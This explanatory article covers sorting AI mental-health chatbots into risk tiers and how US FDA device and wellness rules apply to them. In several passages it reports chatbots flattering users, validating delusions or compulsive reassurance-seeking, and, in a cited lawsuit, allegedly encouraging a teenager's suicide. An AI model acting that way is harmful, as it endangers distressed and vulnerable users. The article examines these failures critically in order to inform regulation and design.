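# Sorting AI mental-health tools by risk: which uses can be released before clinical trial evidence exists

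## What AI mental-health tools are and why their release is disputed

AI mental-health tools are software products that talk with people about their moods, worries or psychiatric symptoms, or that help clinicians care for those people. They range from tools that guide a user through a breathing exercise or book an appointment to ones that hold conversations close to psychotherapy. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised no chatbot for mental-health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. But millions of Americans ask chatbots for mental-health advice, so developers and regulators have to decide which uses are safe enough to release before clinical trial evidence exists.

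### The products

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on any subject. Many people use them for mental-health care, although their makers did not design them for it. Purpose-built chatbots have narrower uses. GAO's examples are education about mental health, instructions for breathing or therapeutic exercises, and support between visits to a counsellor. Some also offer techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment in which patients learn to test and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a brief for a medical-informatics policy summit, notes that such systems typically run without a clinician taking part in real time.

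Companion chatbots offer a relationship. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which writes briefings for Congress, describes them as products for entertainment, friendship or intimacy, emotional well-being and the care of older people. It adds that people use general-purpose chatbots in the same way, so a product's label is a poor guide to what people use it for. For example, someone may open ChatGPT for help with a cover letter and later talk to it about their divorce.

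Tools for clinicians don't have to interact with patients. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that summarise therapy sessions, help draft treatment plans, or simulate patients for trainees to practise with. An American Psychological Association survey found that more than half of psychologists were using AI in their daily work by 2025, according to *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care* (Petrova, 2025).

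A human in the loop is a person, usually a clinician, who reviews or approves a system's outputs before or soon after they take effect, such as a therapist who corrects a draft summary before it enters the patient's record. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for the agency's outside advisers, contrasts this arrangement with an autonomous system and treats the difference as important to both benefit and risk. A crisis-line number on the screen does not meet the definition, because nobody sees the conversation unless the user calls.

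### Scripted and generated replies

In a scripted chatbot, people write every reply in advance, along with the rules for choosing among them. For example, if the user taps "anxious", the program shows a particular exercise. Some scripted products use AI to sort what the user types into categories, but every reply still comes from a fixed library, which a clinician can read in full before release. However, if a user sends a message that the writers did not foresee, the reply will not fit.

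*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a large language model as a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a fragment of a word. A chatbot that runs on such a model builds its reply one token at a time, and each choice depends on the whole conversation so far. Developers usually leave some randomness in the choice, so the same message can produce different replies.

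Nobody can read all of those replies beforehand. Even if users had only ten possible messages to choose from at each turn, a twenty-turn conversation could take 10 to the power of 20 different paths, and real users can type anything. The FDA calls these "unbounded outputs". Testers can only sample the conversations, so they may miss an important one. According to the FDA paper, developers also expect to change the underlying models rapidly, so a product may come to differ from the version that testers examined.

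Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, bears directly on mental health. GAO reports that there is no universal way to turn it off. Companies have to adjust the hidden instructions and reward signals that shape a model's behaviour, and users have to change their own settings or prompts. Easy agreement does little damage in a conversation about holiday plans, but a depressed person who writes that their family would be better off without them needs a reply that contests the thought.

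### How many people use them

GAO reports that in 2025 almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to a chatbot for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching share from a national survey, 19.2%, or about 8 million people. This figure includes anyone who had ever sought such advice, even once. Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly, and 63.3% had told nobody about it.

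The same team's previous survey found 13.1%. The newer paper dates that survey to 2024, but the original paper, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, gives its dates as February and March 2025. The rise therefore took about nine months, though changes in question wording may account for part of it.

Other surveys differ in whom they cover and what they count. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, and Pew Research Center, in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), both polled American adults in general. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study of adults who already use generative AI. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a University of Oxford survey of students in England.

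| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Mental-health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
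| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help | Nearly a third |
| Dolan | 24,132 students in England, February–May 2025 | Mental-health support from a general-purpose chatbot in the past year | 2.7% |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. KFF and Pew ran their polls within two weeks of each other, but KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up symptoms or compared treatments. In the KFF poll, 9% of adults said they had talked through personal concerns with an AI, as with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure for emotional support. The English result is harder to reconcile with the American one. "Mental health support" is a narrower phrase than advice when sad or stressed, the schools were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and nearly 8,000 students stopped before they reached the question.

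*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts conversations instead of people, using an automated classifier on 620,699 public ChatGPT transcripts. The classifier identified a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of the conversations, and mental-health content of any kind in 4.90%, 23 times as many.

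The widely quoted figure of 48.7% comes from a survey of language-model users with mental-health conditions, and it is wrong when applied to all US adults. TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health* applied it that way, stating that this share of US adults had used an AI chatbot for psychological support in the past year. The survey, announced in Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025), sampled 499 adults on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026), participants had to be US residents who reported an ongoing mental-health condition and had used a language model in the past year. About 243 of them said they had used one for psychological support. KFF's figure for adults in general is a third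 as large.

For a decision about release, who the users are matters at least as much as how many there are. Gawel reported that almost half of adults who use generative AI and are in severe psychological distress turn to it for help. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults used AI this way, and that only 42% of those who had consulted AI about their mental health followed up with a professional. The English students seem better connected, since 92.1% of the chatbot users had also found support elsewhere, mostly from friends, family or services. Even so, 63.2% wanted more support. Some users are only mildly stressed and have a therapist to turn to, but a developer who assumes this of everyone will badly misjudge others.

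### The need they answer

In 2025, 54.6 million American adults had a mental illness, and 50.9% of them received any treatment, leaving nearly 27 million with none, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental-health and addiction services. Among adolescents who had a major depressive episode, 57.7% received treatment. These figures make access to care look somewhat better than it is, because a single counselling session in twelve months counts as treatment.

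A shortage of providers is part of the problem. KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* reports that 137 million people live in areas that the government classes as short of mental-health professionals, where the workforce meets about 27% of the need. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) adds that the health system discourages providers from accepting insurance, which leaves many people without affordable options.

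More therapists would not reach everyone, though. SAMHSA asked people who felt they needed treatment but had not received it why they hadn't. The most common reason, given by 72.9%, was a belief that they should have handled the problem on their own. Cost was second at 61.4%, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get help. A free chatbot that people can use on their phones without anyone else knowing suits the first group unusually well, but it also makes it easier for them never to see a professional.

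### What would count as evidence

Clinical-grade evidence means controlled trials in a product's intended users, with a suitable comparison group, validated outcomes and a record of harms. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the product or a comparison group so that, on average, the groups differ only in what they receive. The comparison group is essential because distress rises and falls on its own. People tend to enrol when they feel worst, and many would have felt better two months later without any help.

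The meaning of a trial result depends on the comparison group. With a waitlist control, the comparison group receives nothing during the trial and gets the product afterwards. This design is inexpensive and seems fair to participants, but only the treated group has the attention and hope that come with a new treatment, which alone can improve mood. The FDA notes that placebo responses are high in behavioural-health studies. It describes trials with a sham or active control, which matches the product in everything except its therapeutic element. An example is a similar-looking app that takes up as much of the user's time.

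Researchers usually measure the outcome with a symptom score. The PHQ-9, the standard example for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 27, with higher totals meaning worse symptoms. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way on a scale from 0 to 21. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) classifies GAD-7 scores of 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate and 15 or more as severe.

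An average score can improve while a few participants get much worse, so investigators also record adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during the trial, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, whether or not the product caused it. Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If 300 people use a chatbot and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100, or 10,000 people among a million users. This is because, when no events occur, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants.

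User satisfaction cannot substitute for any of this. In the youth survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had asked chatbots for advice rated it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that such ratings may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice.

### The dispute

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices and fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, but no AI-enabled device for mental health. A year later GAO found that the FDA had still not authorised any mental-health chatbots. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation. Some developers have run or are running randomised trials, and the experts GAO cites want more and better trials before any chatbot replaces professional care.

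Clinical trials of these tools will take years. A survey of a thousand young people, conducted in November 2025, was published in June 2026, and a trial also needs time for recruitment, weeks of treatment and follow-up. By the time the results appear, the developer may well have replaced the model.

People who favour releasing the milder tools early point to this delay. They argue that if a carefully limited product is held back, many of its would-be users will keep using general-purpose chatbots that no regulator has reviewed for mental-health care, rather than see a therapist. Some sceptics of AI therapy also accept a few uses. Mill Brown, chief medical officer of the mental-health company Spring Health, told TechTarget that chatbots can give basic information and handle low-risk work such as customer service and administration, but lack the elements that make therapy effective.

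Opponents doubt that mild uses stay mild. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a risk assessment by a non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated teenagers' use of chatbots for mental health support "Unacceptable". It acknowledged that the systems had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but still judged them unsafe across the range of conditions, including ordinary anxiety and depression. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian brought against OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Public opinion leans towards the opponents, though it is weak evidence of actual harm. In a Pew poll summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026),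 36% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, and 17% thought they do more to help.

Grando and Solomonides illustrate the opponents' worry with an invented patient, Nico, who leaves hospital after a month of treatment for substance misuse. No outpatient support is available, so his care team recommends a chatbot without telling him that it cannot manage a crisis. Over several weeks he comes to rely on it and tells it things that he no longer tells his therapist or family. It answers his hopelessness with generic encouragement, and no alert reaches a clinician. The messages were dangerous because a recently discharged patient was relying on them and nobody else knew how he was, even though motivational messages would look harmless on almost any list of product features.

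## Describing a use and placing it in a risk tier

A risk tier is a group of uses that have similar potential for harm and are therefore subject to the same requirements for evidence and oversight. Tiers let a regulator require much less evidence and oversight for an appointment-booking tool than for an automated therapist. The lowest tier should contain only low-risk uses, meaning those whose plausible failures are mild, noticeable and reversible for the people who will actually use the tool. Nico's chatbot would not have qualified for this tier because its failures went unnoticed.

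Several sorting schemes exist, but none has general support. In June 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI brought together clinicians, policymakers, developers and patient advocates. According to the institute's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), there is still no broad consensus on where a wellness feature ends and a clinical function begins.

### What to record first

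Small differences in how a product is used can move it to another tier, so the description has to come first. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) suggests that manufacturers describe the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, and the software's inputs and outputs. They should also name any contraindications (circumstances that make a product unsuitable for someone). For a product that talks with people about their mental health, seven facts matter most.

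A description should first state what the system does, in more detail than "helps with depression." *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024) divides outpatient care into five tasks: triage (judging how urgently someone needs help), diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and documentation. A tool that only drafts session notes does one of these tasks, and a clinician can correct its mistakes. A system that assesses people, chooses a treatment and delivers it does several, so a mistake in the assessment can lead to the wrong treatment.

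The developer also needs to know who the users are and how severe their problems are. Grabb and colleagues imagine an AI system that sorts a clinic's waiting list of people with depressive symptoms into four groups, ranging from symptoms too mild for a diagnosis to severe depression. The AI would care for the two milder groups alone and share the care of the other two with clinicians. This plan depends on the system sorting people correctly, and the clinic has medical records to work from, which a consumer app usually lacks.

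The autonomy level is how much the system does without a clinician's involvement. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that this level can differ between functions of one product. For example, software may gather information by itself while a person still makes the decision. The psychotherapy framework described in the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* also starts with what people are automating and how much.

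The developer should record how open-ended the conversation is, because testers can check only a sample of a language model's possible replies. A clinical psychologist interviewed for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) said that the unpredictability of these replies changes the safety calculation.

Errors also differ in how quickly people would notice them. Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-ready AI in mental health*, distinguish acute harms, which occur within one exchange, from cumulative harms, which build up over many sessions. If a chatbot gives dangerous information to a suicidal user, anyone who reads the transcript can see the failure. Their example of cumulative harm is a user who consults a chatbot for weeks before every decision, describes it as the only one who understands, and puts off contacting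 a clinician. A reviewer checking those messages one at a time might find nothing wrong.

The last factor is whether the harm can be reversed. Someone who feels dizzy during a breathing exercise can stop, but a person who spends six months with a chatbot that doesn't help their depression cannot get that time back, and may have lost a job or a relationship as well.

Three invented products show what such a description looks like:

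| | Mood journal that replies | Between-session homework coach | Chatbot for untreated depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Comments on a daily entry and asks a question | Gives feedback on worksheets set by a therapist | Delivers a course of CBT |
| Users | Any adult who downloads it | The therapist's own patients | Adults with depression and no clinician |
| Severity | Presumed mild, but unknown | Known to the therapist | Mild to severe |
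| Autonomy level | Full, within a small task | Partial: the therapist sets the exercises and reads them weekly | Full |
| Conversation | Any topic, short replies | Free text about a set exercise | Any topic, long conversations |
| When someone would notice an error | Possibly never | Usually by the next session | Possibly only in a crisis |
| Reversibility | Good, unless it misses a crisis | Good for most exercises | Poor if treatment fails or it misses suicide risk |

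### Sorting by condition and by the role of the information

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) set out the matrix that regulators most often start from. The matrix is not a legal classification, and the 2025 document supplements it. One axis is the seriousness of the condition. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. A serious condition is often curable and usually less urgent, but timely treatment still matters to prevent irreversible consequences. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

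The other axis is what people do with the software's output. It may treat or diagnose, which leads to action immediately or soon. It may "drive" clinical management by aiding treatment, guiding the next step or picking up early signs of illness. Or it may only inform, for instance by listing treatment options. The FDA reproduces the resulting categories, with IV having the highest impact on patients or public health:

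| Role of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about care | I | I | II |
| Drives the next step in care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Under a note in the 2014 document, a serious condition counts as critical when lay people use software for it without support from specialised professionals. This rule matters a great deal for chatbots.

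The chatbot for untreated depression therefore belongs in Category IV, because depression is at least a serious condition, the product treats it, and its users have no professional support. The homework coach aids a treatment that a therapist directs, so it belongs in Category II. If the therapist stops reading the worksheets, users lose that support and the coach moves up to Category III, even though the software is unchanged. The journal would fall in Category I if everyday low mood counts as a non-serious condition. However, the matrix covers only software with a medical purpose, so a maker that offers the journal only for "daily reflection" may keep it outside the matrix.

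A product's risk category depends heavily on its intended use, meaning what it is for, judged from its maker's claims, labelling and design. IMDRF acknowledges that other factors affect safety, such as the technology and its transparency, but these do not change the category. A scripted CBT program and a generative one with the same intended use therefore fall in the same category, although the generative one is far harder to check.

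The matrix also fits conversation poorly. Its categories suit software that supplies information for a healthcare decision, such as a program that flags a suspicious scan, but in a therapy chatbot the conversation is itself the treatment. A reply that only explains what hopelessness is would count as informing, even though it could affect what a desperate person does next.

### Sorting by autonomy

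In *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) sort uses into three stages by how the AI and the therapist divide the work, with CBT for insomnia as the example. An assistive system might talk with a patient to collect last week's sleep diary before an ordinary session. A collaborative system would draft a summary of the diary and a new sleep schedule, which the therapist would check and adapt before discussing them with the patient. A fully autonomous system would deliver the whole course of treatment without a therapist reviewing it first.

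They expect concrete, standardised work, such as planning activities, to suit automation sooner than Socratic questioning, in which a therapist uses questions to help a patient examine a belief. They also warn that therapists at the collaborative stage may not check the AI's drafts properly, especially if they have taken on more patients because of its help. A product that nominally has a human in the loop can still get very little review, so a developer should record how many minutes the reviewer has for each patient.

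Stade and colleagues consider feedback on homework an imminent use. In their example, a patient offers "I've always felt this way" as evidence of being unlovable, and the model reminds them that evidence means facts. The homework coach is assistive because it handles a small part of a treatment that a therapist runs. The chatbot for untreated depression is fully autonomous. The journal doesn't clearly fit any of the stages, because they describe AI entering a therapist's practice and the journal is used without a therapist. It performs a task as small as an assistive system's with as little oversight as an autonomous one.

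Stade and colleagues compare their stages to the development of self-driving cars. Some other fields have borrowed the car industry's full scale, which has six levels defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) explains that a level 0 car offers only warnings and momentary assistance, a level 2 car supports both steering and speed, and a level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions. Level 5 is full automation. The dentistry framework notes that researchers in medical robotics have proposed six similar levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation for AI agents in general, in which a level 1 system carries out one automated task and a level 5 system does everything without oversight.

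Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, argue that this scale suits therapy badly. A passenger can sleep through a journey in a level 4 car, but therapy only works if patients take an active part. They also point out that a simple system can have a great deal of autonomy with patients and limited clinical effectiveness. This second objection matters more for risk, because a carmaker that removes the driver too soon will soon see crashes, while a developer can release a fully autonomous chatbot in an app store with no clinician involved, and poor results may go unnoticed for months.

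An alternative scale rates systems by capability rather than autonomy. A level 2 system can carry out a single technique coherently within a session, a level 3 system can keep track of a patient over weeks, and a level 4 system can handle most of a treatment and refer uncertain cases to a human. Level 5, a system able to treat almost anyone, remains hypothetical. These levels are not risk tiers, since a depressed person with no clinician is in more danger from a chatbot that loses track between sessions than from one that doesn't. High autonomy combined with low capability should worry a developer, and identifying that combination requires both scales.

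### Sorting by task or by promise

Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, reviewed 27 studies and ended with a three-tier proposal that sorts mainly by task:

- Tier 1, with minimal supervision, covers education about mental health, wellness support and between-session homework.
- Tier 2, with clinician monitoring, covers established therapy techniques for mild to moderate problems.
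- Tier 3, with a human continuously in the loop, covers crises, severe illness and unsupervised use by minors.

They say that the scheme is their own proposal, not a finding of the review, and that no one has validated it. Validating it would mean showing, for instance, that Tier 1 products cause fewer serious incidents than Tier 2 products.

The journal and the homework coach fit Tier 1. The depression chatbot belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3, depending on how ill its users are. Both of those tiers require a clinician, but the chatbot is meant for people who don't have one, so the scheme in effect forbids it until someone provides one. The entry for minors likewise in effect forbids unsupervised use, because it requires a human to be continuously in the loop.

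*Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use* is stricter about products like the journal. In it, the psychiatrist Brenner proposes six levels modelled on the safety levels that the AI company Anthropic uses for catastrophic risks. Apps for mood tracking and conversational support sit at level 3 and require human oversight, because users may mistake them for therapy and the apps may miss people at high risk. This is one clinician's preliminary proposal, but the reasoning applies directly to the journal.

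Cooper and colleagues sort mental-health tools by what they promise. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy and clinical care, and analysed more than 100 policy documents. Their scheme covers tools that people use without a clinician's supervision, and compares them with over-the-counter medicines, primary care, nutritional supplements and yoga instructors. A tool resembles an over-the-counter medicine if it guarantees relief for people with a particular condition, as a chatbot that had succeeded in trials might. It resembles primary care if it also takes responsibility for referring people it cannot help. Tools that resemble supplements or yoga instructors promise only that generally healthy people will feel better. Unlike a supplement, which is a fixed product, an instructor can strengthen or spoil the benefit through their teaching.

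The paper compares an AI journal that guides reflection to a yoga instructor, so the mood journal fits easily in that category. The homework coach falls outside the scheme because a therapist supervises it. The depression chatbot should meet the standard of a medicine or of primary care. But if its maker guarantees nothing, it resembles a supplement, even though its users are just as ill. The paper is inconsistent about such products, listing an unvalidated CBT chatbot as a supplement in one place and comparing such tools to yoga instructors in another.

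The analogies are most useful for deciding what to test. For tools like medicines or primary care, the experts put safety, effectiveness and equal access first. For tools like supplements or yoga instructors, they worried less about whether the tool worked and more about people using it in place of clinical care or friends. The journal's developer should therefore find out whether users put off seeing a doctor or see less of other people, which a symptom score would not measure. Some experts did not consider supplement-like tools responsible designs, because the tools do so little good.

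### Where the schemes disagree

| Scheme | Mood journal | Homework coach | Chatbot for untreated depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF | Category I, or outside the matrix | Category II | Category IV |
| Stade and colleagues | No clear place | Assistive | Fully autonomous |
| Shankar and colleagues | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 or 3 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Yoga instructor | Outside the scheme | Over-the-counter medicine or primary care |

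All four schemes rank the depression chatbot as the most demanding of the products, although its maker can get a lower rating under Cooper and colleagues' scheme by making more modest claims about it. The schemes differ on which safeguard to add. A high IMDRF category points to closer scrutiny of the device, Shankar and colleagues would add a clinician, and the primary-care standard calls for a guaranteed referral.

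The journal's tier varies between schemes because some classify a tool by its task and others by its oversight. Classifying by task puts the journal in Tier 1, since commenting on a diary entry is a small task. Brenner focuses on oversight, because a distressed person may be writing the entry and nobody else is reading it.

The homework coach is hard to place in a single tier because "homework" covers very different exercises. Stade and colleagues mention a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who fears leaving the house and lives in a neighbourhood with high crime. A common treatment is exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear, so the homework might be a walk alone. A coach that encouraged the walk without knowing the neighbourhood could put the patient in physical danger, but the walk would still count as between-session homework in Tier 1. The developer should place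 each exercise in a tier separately and leave exposure to the therapist.

Each scheme leaves out something that another covers, so it makes sense to place a product in at least two of them, one based on the condition and one based on autonomy. If the resulting tiers differ, it is worth finding out why before accepting the lower one. Legal categories, such as the FDA's three or those in Illinois's statute, determine which rules apply and do not necessarily match any of these tiers.

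### One product, different users

Every scheme here assigns a tier to a product, but the danger depends partly on who uses it. IMDRF counts fragile patients, and Shankar and colleagues single out minors, but both consider only groups that the developer has in mind, and people outside those groups can still download the app.

Suppose the journal replies to a worried entry by saying that the worry is understandable and everything is probably fine. Most people would find this mildly comforting, but for someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), seeking reassurance can be part of the illness. Stanford HAI warns that chatbots that validate their users may reinforce compulsive patterns, and a psychiatric nurse practitioner told Cooper and colleagues that therapy chatbots might worsen obsessive thinking in people with undiagnosed OCD. Grabb and colleagues give the example of a person with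 schizophrenia who asks for help removing a chip from their brain, where going along with the request could lead to serious injury.

Shankar and colleagues report such differences even in a structured exercise. In their study of 15,531 people using a five-step CBT tool, males, adolescents and users from the Middle East and North Africa had systematically worse outcomes. Balcombe and colleagues say that loneliness, trauma, dementia, previous psychosis and social isolation may also raise the risk from emotionally immersive use. They call their central concepts provisional, so a developer cannot yet turn that list into a risk score.

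Sorting each product strictly by its most vulnerable foreseeable user would put almost every consumer chatbot in the top tier, because anyone might open a consumer app during a crisis. The tiers would then barely distinguish one chatbot from another. The rule is still a reasonable caution for products that children or people with severe illness can easily reach. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* asks whether even chatbots that claim no therapeutic role should be freely accessible to vulnerable people such as children.

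Screening is more selective. Balcombe and colleagues recommend checking whether AI support suits a person's profile and goals or whether they need human care. For example, the journal could ask new users to complete the PHQ-9 and direct those with high scores elsewhere. This would catch some people who are already very depressed, but it would miss those who become depressed after signing up. It would also miss undiagnosed OCD, because the PHQ-9 only screens for depression. The experts Cooper and colleagues interviewed also pointed out that turning users away can conflict with a company's financial interests.

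A product can instead monitor users for signs that they need more help. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* suggests that chatbots can support practice between sessions and direct users to human care when their problems are risky, complex or long-lasting. Passing a user from the AI to a crisis line, clinician or emergency service is called escalation. Adding it can raise a product's category in the IMDRF matrix, which counts triage and the detection of early signs of illness as driving clinical management. Under a literal reading, a journal that looks for suicide risk drives clinical management in a critical situation, which would move it from Category I to Category III. The higher category correctly reflects that people may come to rely on the detector and that its misses can be fatal. But it would also give a maker who wanted to stay in the lowest category a reason to leave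 the detector out.

Limiting what the product can say also reduces the problem. A journaling tool that chooses among 40 replies written by clinicians cannot affirm a user's belief that there is a chip in their brain. It can still answer a suicidal entry with a gratitude exercise, so restricting the replies prevents many harmful statements but not the harm of failing to respond to a crisis.

The homework coach is used under a therapist who knows the patient's diagnosis, decides whether the tool suits them and sees them again within days. Its IMDRF category does not reflect this supervision. The journal's developer knows almost nothing about its users, so there is a good case for treating the coach as the safer of the two, although the matrix puts it in a higher category. That case holds only during the therapy, because a patient who keeps the app after the final session has a chatbot for depression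 and no clinician. This is scope creep, where a product comes to do more, or to be used for more, than its developer designed and assessed it for. The coach's low tier should therefore end with the therapy, and so should the patient's access unless the developer has assessed the coach for use without a therapist.

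## Deciding whether US federal law treats a product as wellness support or a medical device

US federal law does not use these tiers. Whether the FDA regulates a product depends mainly on its intended use. A developer can work out the likely answer by asking, in order, whether the software meets the legal definition of a medical device, whether the law excludes it as healthy-lifestyle software, whether it is a low-risk general wellness product, and whether the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for products of its kind. If the software meets the definition and none of the three exceptions applies, the company usually needs FDA review before selling it.

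*FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025) gives one mental-health example for each of three categories: software that is not a device, software that may be a device but that the FDA does not oversee, and software that it oversees. Guerrieri, who leads the agency's work on digital behavioural health, presented it to the FDA's outside advisers at their November 2025 meeting on generative AI.

### The definition of a device

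The law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body other than by chemical means. A chatbot offered as a treatment for depression meets this definition, even though it is only text on a phone.

The classification therefore depends on how the FDA establishes what a product is for. In its paper for the November meeting, the FDA explains that intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the company says, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A disclaimer counts as evidence but does not settle the question. If a company calls its app "not a treatment" in the terms of service but promises relief from panic disorder in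 its adverts, the FDA has good grounds for calling the app a device.

The FDA applies these tests to each software function separately, and one app may have several. An app's therapy module can meet the definition of a medical device even when its daily tips do not.

### The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the definition of a medical device. Software is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Guerrieri gives the example of an app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and promote a positive outlook.

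This exclusion does not depend on how risky a product is. A company could argue that its stress chatbot falls outside the definition no matter how badly it might answer a suicidal user. The FDA could reply that a program that discusses hopelessness with anyone who raises it is not "unrelated" to disease. The FDA would be unlikely to make that argument about a list of tips, because the tips are the same whatever the user is feeling.

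### The general wellness policy

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2019 version, makes risk part of the decision. A product qualifies as a general wellness product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and other people. The FDA does not intend to examine whether qualifying products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the device rules, including those on registration, labelling, manufacturing quality and the reporting of harms.

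The first part of the test allows two kinds of claim. One kind concerns general health and mentions no disease. The FDA's permitted subjects include relaxation, stress management, sleep, self-esteem and mental acuity, so a product can claim that it "helps you manage stress". Claiming that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder" would disqualify it, and the FDA's guidance includes almost exactly that example.

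The other kind of claim may name a disease, but only by linking it to a healthy lifestyle. The FDA's example is software that records how someone sleeps, works and exercises, marketed with the claim that healthy habits "may help living well with anxiety". The company must use either this wording or "may help to reduce the risk of". The link between the lifestyle choice and the disease must also be generally accepted, with support in peer-reviewed publications or statements from professional organisations.

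Under the guidance, a product fails the second part if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls, such as lasers or radiation. The listed examples of products that fail include tanning lamps, implants and a device that stimulates the brain electrically to improve memory. All of them can injure the body directly, whereas a chatbot does harm through what it tells someone or fails to detect.

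The guidance never mentions AI, but its third question covers any technology that may pose a risk, which could include a model that encourages a user's delusions. A chatbot therefore may not count as low-risk even though it doesn't pierce the skin or emit radiation. The FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerised behavioural therapy, so a chatbot that delivers a course of CBT may fail the low-risk test even if its advertising mentions only stress.

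The FDA states that inclusion under its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. A company that advertises a product's wellness status as a sign of quality is therefore misleading its customers.

### Enforcement discretion

Some software may be a device because it relates to a disease, but poses little risk. The FDA can choose not to enforce the device rules on such software, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Guerrieri gives the example of an app that helps patients diagnosed with anxiety keep up their coping skills by offering a "Skill of the Day", a behavioural technique they can use when their anxiety rises. Because the app is for people with a diagnosis, it is hard to describe as unrelated to a disease.

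The FDA's list of such functions extends this example to people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and OCD. It also covers reminders and motivational guidance for people recovering from addiction, apps that let a user place a pre-specified call to a nurse or emergency services, and symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and advise the user when to consult a professional.

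If the mood journal asked new users to complete the PHQ-9 and told high scorers that they might have depression, this function would be related to diagnosis, and the healthy-lifestyle exclusion would probably not cover it. However, it resembles the symptom checklists on the list, so the developer may be able to add it without FDA review. Nothing on the list closely resembles a model that reads every journal entry for signs of suicide risk.

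The list fits generative products poorly. Its entries describe simple tools such as audio messages and questionnaires, and the only dated addition is from 2016. The FDA has told its advisers that its approach to software also applies to generative AI, but its published examples include no generative chatbot. A model that picks one breathing exercise from a clinician's library would stay close to the "Skill of the Day". If it then spent an hour discussing why the patient feels anxious, it would be much more like therapy.

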